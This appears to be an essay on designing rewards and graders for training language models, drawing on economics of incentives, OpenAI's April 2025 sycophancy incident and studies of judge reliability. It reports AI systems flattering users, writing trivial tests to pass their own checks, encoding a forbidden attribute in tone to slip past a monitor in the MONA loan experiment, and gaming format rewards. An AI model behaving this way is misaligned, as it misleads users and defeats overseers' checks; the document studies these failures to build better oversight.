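A supervisor who can see the real contribution can improve on this by paying a second bonus, $b$, for good work. Because no court can enforce that promise, the firm may be tempted to call good work poor and keep the money. It will pay only if

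$$V(b) \geq r\,b$$

where $V(b)$ is the profit it expects in each later period if workers go on trusting it, and $r$ is the rate at which it discounts the future. In Baker and colleagues' worked example, a firm with a discount rate of 5% can credibly promise the ideal bonus of 1. At 7% the most it can promise is about 0.89, and at 10% workers shouldn't believe any promise.

With both bonuses, the bonus on the measured result shrinks to $(1-b)/(1+\text{Var}(\mu))$, so it provides the incentive that the bonus based on judgement does not. The welding-equipment maker Lincoln Electric paid its workers in roughly this way. About half their pay depended on the number of items they produced and the rest on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. Productivity was more than twice the industry average, though we can't tell from one firm how much the ratings contributed.

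Trust plays a different part in training a model, because a policy can't refuse to work for a dishonest grader. Each update follows from the score, whatever the policy was led to expect. The developer has to trust the assessment instead, a difficulty that doesn't arise in the basic economic model because it assumes the supervisor sees the worker's contribution perfectly. Baker and colleagues also consider supervisors with biases that workers can exploit. The more distorted the supervisor's opinion becomes, the more weight should shift from it to the objective measure. During training the distortion tends to grow, as the policy finds outputs that the judge overrates. The economic case for adding judgement is therefore stronger for a short run than for a long one.

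Baker and colleagues also describe a supervisor who decides how much a measured result should count. If conditions on a particular day made a high figure easy to reach, the supervisor lowers the payment for it. Similarly, a code reviewer could reduce the credit for passing a test when the program merely recognises the test's inputs. The reviewer could point to the offending lines, so even this use of judgement would satisfy the weaker form of the rule.

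### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened.

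OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

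Before release, OpenAI's standard tests gave generally positive results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they talked about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease and began the release on 24 April. By that Sunday the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

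Critics of the strict rule can fairly say that the measurements supported release and only an impression counted against it. OpenAI now says its decision to release was wrong, and a company that relied only on measurements would have made the same mistake.

But the added reward also rested on impressions, since a thumbs-up records only a user's overall reaction. The trial with users had the same weakness, so it was unlikely to expose the fault. The testers' unease was a useful warning about the finished model because nobody had trained the model to please them. If OpenAI had used their approval as a reward, the model might have learned to seem right to them too.

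OpenAI doesn't explain what its primary reward signal consisted of, so either checks or other people's judgements could have been restraining the sycophancy. The company's explanation is also an early assessment and isn't based on comparing training runs with and without the user ratings.

Afterwards OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It gave hands-on testing more weight, planned an optional early testing phase for users, and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Those tests let the company measure part of what the experts had vaguely sensed. People still judge the rest when deciding whether to block a release, but their judgement is not used in the reward.

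### Approval as the target

Some researchers think an overseer's approval can be a better target than results. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which would choose the action their overseer would rate most highly instead of pursuing an outcome. Such an agent would have no reason to reach a goal in a way its overseer would reject.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method for tasks with several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that come after it. An early step that weakens a later test can therefore pay off, even if the overseer never notices the connection. MONA gives the step $a_i$, taken in situation $s_i$, credit only for

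$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, based on how useful the step seems likely to be. The overseer must decide this by foresight, without seeing what the step led to.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. When trained with MONA on the same rewards, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on a separate, high-quality set of tests.

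Another experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether their cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality while a monitor watched, then decide from the rewritten text alone. Under ordinary training, it learned to hide the nationality in its tone by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't flag this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

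Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with a measured outcome. They passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the outcome as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the policy learned to influence the fixed model through the tone of its summaries. This is awkward for a rule that prefers measurement, because the measured outcome created an incentive that the forecast had avoided.

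The experiments provide weaker evidence about overall impressions, however, because the graders answered narrow questions, such as whether a test was correct or a summary mentioned nationality. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. The benefit seems to have come more from cutting each step off from later rewards than from the quality of the overseer's judgement. A third task, in which a simple agent pushed boxes around a grid, did test poorer foresight. Noise in the approval made good behaviour less reliable, but the agent could still do well without cheating if training looked a suitable number of steps ahead.

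MONA removes the incentive to prepare a deception in one step and profit from it in another. An assistant installing software would gain nothing from disabling its error messages now to make a later report look better. But it would still gain from making the present step look more promising than it is. Sycophancy and misplaced polish need only one step, so MONA does not prevent them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Writing a leaflet in one go is a single step, so for that task MONA is the same as ordinary training on approval. The problem of yes-men may even get worse, because MONA excludes, by design, the results that could correct an overseer's mistaken belief.

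The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder but later admired it. The researchers designed MONA for systems much more capable than people, and for those in use in January 2025 they recommended closer monitoring instead.

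### Answers that keep impressions out of the reward

A defender of the rule can accept that an incomplete reward does damage and propose optimising it less. In the recommendation example, the designers would have done best to stop at a utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that they could also keep revising the reward to include the attributes that currently give the most benefit for the resources they use. In the example, that benefit is $1/(2s)$ for an attribute at level $s$. It starts at 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so rewarding revenue is right at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, the benefits are equal and optimisation should stop. Each revision is sure to help only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the revisions. Somebody must also know which attribute matters most at each point, which requires judging the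 qualities the reward leaves out.

Limits can replace some targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that employers rely on restrictions when performance is hard to measure. An office may ban personal telephone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of the day. A developer could set a maximum length for the leaflet and require that most test readers answer questions about it correctly, with no extra credit for doing better. The penalty that worked for the Indian-language model's reasoning was a limit of this kind. Once a policy meets its limits, sacrificing other qualities does not raise its score. Limits still require some measurement, though, so they cannot protect a quality that nobody can measure even roughly.

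If the work can be divided, Holmstrom and Milgrom would give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A developer could train one model hard on extracting doses and warnings, and leave the writing to a second model that has had little or no reinforcement. The second model could still drop a dose while improving a sentence, so the developer would have to check its text against the extracted list.

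Developers can also use expert judgement to choose which model to release, without making it a reward. If experts choose one of ten finished models, their choice conveys at most 3.3 bits of information about their preferences ($\log_2 10$), whereas a training run can use millions of scores. A policy therefore has far less opportunity to adapt to the experts' weaknesses, unless the developer keeps retraining and resubmitting models until the experts approve. However, selection can't teach the policy anything, so if all ten models write confusing leaflets, the experts can only reject them.

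## Deciding whether a quality can be measured

A designer who wants to reward accuracy in a medicine leaflet has to decide how to grade it. A program could look for every dose, or a pharmacist could read and judge the whole text. A quality may be measurable by one method but not the other, so each test of measurability applies to a quality together with its grader. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, because an early failure often shows how to repair the method.

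### The evidence in front of the grader

A grader has enough evidence if a careful person could settle the question from the same material. A grader checking the doses in a leaflet therefore also needs the manufacturer's text.

Evaluators tend to disagree when there are gaps in the evidence. HealthBench includes nearly 61,000 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer to a medical question met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% when medical knowledge itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. A quality can therefore be measurable even when the subject is unsettled. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even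 if the gaps were filled.

A grader can also have the evidence and fail to use it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. Each note came in two versions, one with a single error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the versions apart when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not solve the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two systems built this way still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes.

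For the leaflet, the designer should ask a judge "Does the leaflet warn against taking this with warfarin?" rather than "Is anything missing?" The designer should also check the list of facts. When Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes written by clinicians, every one differed from its transcript in some way that mattered.

### The same grader twice

The next step is to have the grader judge the same outputs several times without seeing its earlier verdicts. If the verdicts often change, part of the reward is noise, and GRPO can turn a tiny random difference into a full-sized advantage.

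A judge's average consistency can hide tasks on which its verdicts are unreliable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges repeatedly compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on many tasks, but on eight tasks its verdict flipped more than 20% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's verdict flipped 56% of the time on one reasoning task. People are also inconsistent on borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at the same biopsies and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time when the cells were atypical.

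Sometimes the problem is the wording of the question. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion *non-checkable* if a judge cannot ground its verdict in the evidence, and looks for such criteria by grading repeatedly and with varied wording. In its example, a user wants a new column in one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the others. If an output restyles a heading on another sheet, the criterion "no other sheet is modified" doesn't settle whether the output passes, but adding "including formatting" would settle it.

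A judge can easily be consistent without being accurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, 16 of them for repeatability. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992 out of 1. But when it judged each pair of answers in both orders, one position's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Swapping the order of the answers is therefore a useful addition to any repeat test.

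### Two graders and chance

If a grader agrees with itself, the designer can ask whether a second grader, working independently from the same evidence, reaches the same verdicts. A plain percentage makes agreement look better than it is, because two people who pass most answers will often agree by accident. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

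Suppose two pharmacists grade 100 answers. They both pass 60 and both fail 20, and each passes 10 that the other fails, so they agree on 80%. Each passes 70% of the answers, so by chance they would both pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, agreeing on 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which means they achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance.

The same 80% agreement can also be no better than chance. If both pharmacists pass the same 80 of 100 answers and each fails 10 that the other passes, chance alone would give 82% agreement, and kappa is −0.11. A designer is likely to see this late in training, when most outputs pass.

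Chance agreement may not explain the whole gap between a percentage and kappa, though. Norman and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human choices on 84.9% of the comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of paired answers to general questions, but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but that would only bring kappa down to 0.77. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

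### How far experts agree

Published agreement figures for open-ended work cover a wide range. *BLUEX v2* (2026) tested agreement on answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *PRBench* (2025) on answers to professional questions. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts graded conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts graded emotional support on three qualities.

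| What two experts graded | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answers, by yes-or-no criteria | 0.82 | *BLUEX v2* |
| Emotional support: soothing | 0.80 | *What Users Cannot See* |
| Emotional support: reframing | 0.69 | *What Users Cannot See* |
| Emotional support: endorsing | 0.40 | *What Users Cannot See* |
| Professional answers, by rubric criteria | 0.59 | *PRBench* |
| Conflict resolution and project management | 0.45–0.64 | *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* |

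The samples are small (60 double-graded items for emotional support, for example), and the studies don't all calculate kappa the same way, so small differences between rows mean little. The three figures for emotional support are the most useful to a designer because they come from the same task and suggest that "Is emotional support measurable?" is too broad a question. Training graders also has limits, since the experts who graded conversations had already been through several rounds of calibration.

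HealthBench seems to fall below most of these. Its physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and nearly all cases had exactly two graders. Because 77% of the verdicts were passes, chance agreement would be about 65% and kappa roughly 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in leniency between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so removing the harshest graders would hardly improve agreement. Most of the variation, 81.8%, was specific to the case.

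No kappa threshold makes a quality safe to reward. A common convention labels agreement above 0.6 "substantial", but it was not designed for training. Kappa also can't detect a bias that both graders share, and a model can learn to exploit that bias during training.

Low agreement isn't necessarily final either. When pairs of language models graded how serious each omission in a clinical note was, Fox and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.18 without written guidance and 0.66 with a rubric. The two runs also used different pairs of models and different items, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase.

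The designer should measure agreement on the task itself. Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Llama 3.3 70B have similar kappas against human preferences on MT-Bench, at 0.49 and 0.47. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, Norman and colleagues found kappas of 0.88 and 0.28. Statistics computed from a single grader's verdicts can't replace this measurement. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines one such statistic, which measures whether a grader's verdicts on different criteria tend to go together. The statistic was 0.5223 for a judge and 0.5231 for verdicts without any errors, so it mostly reflected the answers being graded.

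### Agreement on the wrong thing

Two graders can agree because both respond to the same misleading cue. In an experiment by Gehrmann, language models labeled news summaries as supported or unsupported by their articles. Two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while people agreed 73% of the time. But the models he tested matched the human labels on only 70% to 74% of the summaries. The models probably relied on similar features of the text, which were not always the right ones.

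Agreement among judges can't establish *construct validity*, which means that a score measures the quality it is meant to measure and not something that merely tends to accompany it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes such a failure in a system of several AI agents working together. The judge was meant to count false claims, but it was looking for any statement that conflicted with the facts, so an agent that accurately reported a teammate's mistake was counted as having made one. Three capable judges reproduced the fault, and a fourth presumably would have too, because the fault was in the question they were asked.

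*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with two conditions. A judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and change when it does. Both conditions are necessary because a judge that passes everything would meet the first but fail the second.

They applied the test to scientific claims that might go further than their evidence. For example, an edit could take the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin and extend it to all basins or delete "may". Human annotators decided which edits made the claim stronger. The seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Deleted hedges changed the verdict even less often, 21.0% of the time. These edits were deliberately small, so the judges might do much better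 with gross exaggeration. But small changes matter in a leaflet, where "may cause drowsiness" and "causes drowsiness" give a patient different advice.

Human labels are an imperfect standard for this test. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only the surface form of two answers, such as length, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing quality. The people may still have been judging quality, since better answers often look different, but we can't tell from the votes alone.

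A designer can run the same test on the leaflet in an afternoon. An accuracy grader should fail the text if the designer changes 10 mg to 100 mg, but not if they turn a list into a paragraph.

### Exact tests that reject good code

Checks pass the repeat test automatically, and two copies of the same check always agree, but they can still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real problems in open-source projects. For each task, a model writes a fix, and a program runs tests on it that the model can't see.

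OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so correct fixes without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the task description left out. In one such case, the original programmer had solved three problems at once, and the task described only the last.

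The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are likely to be common among such tasks. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and did not examine the other 362. It was also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because a wrong fix that passes such a test counts as a success.

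The benchmark also partly measured memory. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release history.

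OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers who reviewed the tasks separately put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate is about 30%. The other 445 tasks had no deeper review, so any faults the filter missed would raise the figure. A separate audit of the whole set, in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks with tests that are too easy to pass.

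Those lenient tests would be the more dangerous ones in a reward. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. A policy trained on such tasks would receive credit for incomplete fixes and for guessing names.

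One way to find such faults is to collect several independent solutions and examine where they disagree with the answer key. Hasanbeig and colleagues did this with spreadsheet tasks. Reviewing agents examined 19 rubric changes prompted by the disagreements and found that the benchmark's own solution was wrong in 11 cases.

### Good against better

A grader that is valid overall can still be of little use in training. GRPO often compares rollouts of similar quality, so the grader has to distinguish a good output from a slightly better one. To test whether it can, the designer needs pairs of outputs that are close in quality but that experts can still rank.

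Accuracy can drop sharply on such pairs. Gehrmann describes a benchmark in which a grader must say which of two translations people rated higher. Language models were nearly perfect when the ratings were far apart. When the ratings were close, GPT-4o was right 61% to 80% of the time, depending on the languages, where guessing would give 50%. A much smaller specialised program from 2022 did better than GPT-4o on translations into German and Chinese, so the close pairs could be ranked, and a better grader may be the answer. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed most about borderline answers, though this partly follows from the definition, because Borgohain and Mariathas defined a borderline answer by how evenly the verdicts divided.

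Pass-or-fail checks are especially prone to missing differences in quality. Hasanbeig and colleagues tested 258 pairs of spreadsheets in which one spreadsheet's share of correct target cells was at least five percentage points higher than the other's. The benchmark's exact check scored the two equally or ranked the worse one higher in 84.9% of pairs, in most of these cases very likely because both spreadsheets failed. A rubric written from the task alone made the same errors in 53.9% of pairs, and their repaired rubric made them in 34.1%.

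A missing criterion can also produce a tie. Two spreadsheets may show the same totals, one with live formulas and the other with pasted numbers that won't update. If no criterion mentions formulas, they get the same score. A criterion that every output meets doesn't help compare them, but it may still be worth keeping if it protects something important, since a later version of the policy might stop meeting it.

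### Pressure from training

All these tests use outputs that already exist, and small judges have led to severe reward hacking even when they agreed closely with a reference judge on such outputs. Before training, a designer can at least look for the easiest way to raise the score. If that also improves the quality, the measure has a good chance of remaining valid during training. If the designer can write a bad output that scores well in five minutes, a policy will probably find one too.

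In a small open experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was trained on grade-school mathematics problems using GRPO. It was instructed to solve each problem and put the final answer between two tags. One run rewarded only the tags, which a program can check perfectly. The share of outputs with the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, but accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The easiest way to earn the reward did not involve solving the problem. When the reward was 70% accuracy and 30% format, format rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325.

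The same experiment compared three rules for deciding whether the model had given the right answer. A lenient rule accepted the correct number anywhere in the output, another took the last number, and a strict rule accepted only a number between the tags. Over 500 outputs, the last-number rule made 17 errors, the lenient rule 62 and the strict rule 98. The last-number rule was the most accurate but made the worst reward. On 50 test problems, the model trained with it solved 16, while the models trained with the lenient and strict rules solved 23 and 24, and the untrained model solved 23.

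This is weak evidence about which rule is best. Each result comes from a single run, and the test always took the model's most probable next token. When the model picked tokens partly at random, as it does in training, the lenient rule did best, the last-number rule second and the strict rule worst. But the most faithful rule didn't do best with either method of picking tokens, so accuracy on existing outputs is a doubtful guide to how well a measure will work as a reward.

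### Sorting the leaflet's qualities

Applied to the leaflet, the tests suggest a provisional sorting.

| Group | Quality | Grader and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable by program | Every dose is present and correct | A program compares amount, unit, frequency and patient group with a verified list |
| Checkable by program | The leaflet is not too long | A program counts words against a limit |
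| Gradable against stated evidence | Every warning and interaction keeps its meaning | A pharmacist or judge takes one listed fact at a time and quotes the sentence that conveys it |
| Gradable against stated evidence | Nothing is invented | A pharmacist or judge matches each claim to the manufacturer's text |
| Gradable against stated evidence | Patients can use the leaflet | Lay readers answer set questions, and an answer key decides whether they are right |
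| Left to impression | The tone suits a worried patient | A reader's overall sense |
| Left to impression | The leaflet is well written | A reader's overall sense |

The dose check needs the most care. If it searches only for "10 mg", it will accept a leaflet that gives the adult dose to children. If it requires the manufacturer's exact phrase, it will reject "one tablet, twice a day", as the narrow tests in SWE-bench rejected good code. Comparing the four parts of each dose, with a list of accepted wordings, solves both problems. But a policy could still pass by copying the original dosage table to the end of a confusing leaflet, so the check can show that the doses are present but not that the leaflet is clear.

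Clarity moves out of the last group once the designer stops asking "Is it clear?" and instead asks readers of the leaflet questions such as "How many tablets may you take in one day?" Their answers are evidence that anyone can mark. Collecting them for every rollout would take too long, so a language model might have to answer in the readers' place. The model would be a new grader and would have to pass the tests again, starting with whether its answers come from the leaflet or from information about the medicine in its training.

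Tone might be partly measurable. A leaflet is more reassuring if it tells patients what to do about each side effect it mentions, and two experts could try grading whether it does. If they agree, and their verdicts change when those instructions are added or removed, that part of tone can join the second group. "Well written" fails at an earlier step, because even a grader who has the whole text can't say which evidence would show that it is well written.

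## How personal judgement enters an automatic score

A designer can leave "well written" out of the leaflet's reward and still reward somebody's taste. Every automatic grader depends on earlier choices by people or models, and those choices are not visible in its scores. The table follows a training pipeline from start to finish.

| Where judgement enters | What goes in | What comes out | How it would show |
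|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | People's choices between pairs of answers | A reward model | A bulleted copy of an answer outscores the same content in prose |
| The judge's prompt | The designer's request, plus the judge's own standard wherever the request is vague | A score | Scores move when the designer rewords the request |
| An evaluative word in a criterion | A word such as "clear" or "insightful" | A yes or a no | Judges split on the criterion, or their verdicts follow length |
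| A rubric by a teacher model | The teacher's idea of a good answer | Weighted criteria | Some criteria have no basis in the task |
| The halo effect | One overall impression | Several separate marks | Marks for unrelated qualities rise and fall together |
| Self-preference and preference leakage | Text that resembles the judge's own | A higher score | An unrelated judge ranks the same outputs lower |
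| Selection for fine-tuning | High-scoring rollouts | Example answers without scores | A habit appears on prompts where nothing rewarded it |

### From people's choices to a reward model

A reward model learns which answers people chose, but not why they chose them. If the better answers in its training data often contain lists, it may learn to reward lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such patterns in 2,500 comparisons from the training data of four open reward models. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time.

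The researchers then tested models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one exaggerated feature, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed with the reward models about structure. But on jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. The slight lean towards jargon in the labels may have grown into a preference that most readers did not share, although the labels and the later judgements came from different people.

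Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses helped only a little, reducing average disagreement with people over the five features from 39.4% to 32.5%. Replacing the reward models with language-model judges would introduce different preferences, since the judges preferred flattering answers 75% to 85% of the time and people preferred them about half the time. The thumbs-up ratings in the 2025 sycophancy episode entered OpenAI's reward in the same way as these labels.

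### The request and the words in it

A judge needs no preference labels of its own, because the designer tells it what to look for. If the designer gives no criterion, it has to come from the judge's earlier training. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small Qwen model give each of its own answers a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and trained it on those rewards with GRPO for 600 steps. Zhong ran this 60 times, with two wordings of the request, from the same starting model and with the same prompts in the same order. Each run produced a model that behaved differently. One wrote like a party loyalist, and another learned to announce that its draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the models probably drifted further because the grader changed along with the policy.

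Judges' scores can still differ when the instructions are more detailed. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays. On Portuguese essays scored out of 1,000, the harshest judge's average was 219 points lower than the most lenient judge's, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores. Paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the order of the judges from lenient to harsh (a rank correlation of 0.89), but paraphrasing the English one changed it considerably (0.56). Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 as the judge lowered the average score by 133 points.

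GRPO cancels any deduction that applies equally to every rollout in a group. A judge's harshness matters more when verdicts are yes-or-no, because a harsh judge may fail every rollout and leave no difference in score between them.

An evaluative word can also mean something different to a judge than to a reader. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between text length and judges' verbosity ratings, and 0.44 between text length and people's ratings. Length accounts for about 76% of the variation in judges' ratings but only 19% in people's. People presumably call a long answer verbose only if it wastes words. A reward for "not verbose" based on judges' ratings would mostly penalise length.

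*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates whether the wording of the criteria can hint at a verdict before the judge reads the answer. A designer can check for this by asking a model to predict verdicts from the criteria alone. Accurate predictions are a reason to look closer, but they don't prove bias, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

A judge has much less to decide when told what a correct answer contains. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges graded exam answers with rubrics based on the official solutions. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the judges favoured neither long answers nor their own model family. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. But most of the benefit came from having the official answer, and a quality such as a reassuring tone has none.

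### Rubrics by a teacher model

Experts are expensive, so developers often use a strong model to write the rubrics. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a smaller model that first learns to imitate its teacher's rubrics. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 if a fixed judge using its rubric scores the preferred answer in a pair above the other, and 0 otherwise. The preferences are never in the model's input, but they determine which rubrics it learns to write. The paper treats picking the preferred answer and being faithful to the task as separate aims and measures both.

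Other developers use preferences as a filter. *CDRRM* (2026) and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) keep a rubric only if a judge applying it reaches the original preference. The second paper calls this a weak safeguard against the model's own biases. It works only if the people who supplied the preferences did not share those biases. In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people preferred the answer with lists in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had them, so a criterion that rewarded lists would usually have passed the filter on those pairs. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that rubrics derived from preferences can inherit such artefacts.

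The designer can ask which part of the task requires each criterion in the leaflet's rubric. The manufacturer's warning about alcohol justifies a criterion about alcohol, but "uses an engaging opening" probably came from the teacher.

### One impression, several marks

The *halo effect* occurs when an overall impression influences the marks for separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920. A judge that responds well to a leaflet's opening may also give the leaflet a higher mark for completeness.

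Sunkavalli measured this with the five separate marks each judge gave to each Portuguese essay. The analysis removed the effects of the essay's overall quality, the judge's harshness and the difficulty of each quality. The remaining errors still had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across individual judges.

This correlation makes a rubric less informative than it looks. If $k$ marks have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as the average of

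$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent marks. Five marks with a correlation of 0.26 are therefore worth about two and a half independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.49 they are worth 1.7. The policy also has an easier task, because a single cue that improves the impression can raise all five marks.

Grading each quality in a separate call reduces the halo effect. Among six cheaper judges, it lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main experiments for this reason. Some of the effect remains, probably because the judge still reads the whole text each time.

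Human graders may be no better. On one set of English essays, the median correlation for the judges was 0.19, while the set's two trained human graders had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47. On a second set, the judges' median was 0.37, and the two human graders had correlations of 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open because an earlier comparison, which used different essays for people and judges, suggested the opposite.

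### Judges that favour their own work

*Self-preference* means that a judge overrates its own outputs more than it overrates other models' outputs. Measuring it requires knowing the right verdicts, so in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge their own and one another's outputs against criteria that a program can check. They divided each judge's false-positive rate on its own outputs by its rate on the outputs of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

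On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge this accurate rarely overrates unrelated models, so even a modest number of errors on its own work produces a large ratio. GPT-5's own mistakes may also be harder to spot. When the researchers compared programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and to zero in the easiest. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two judges had a ratio significantly above 1.

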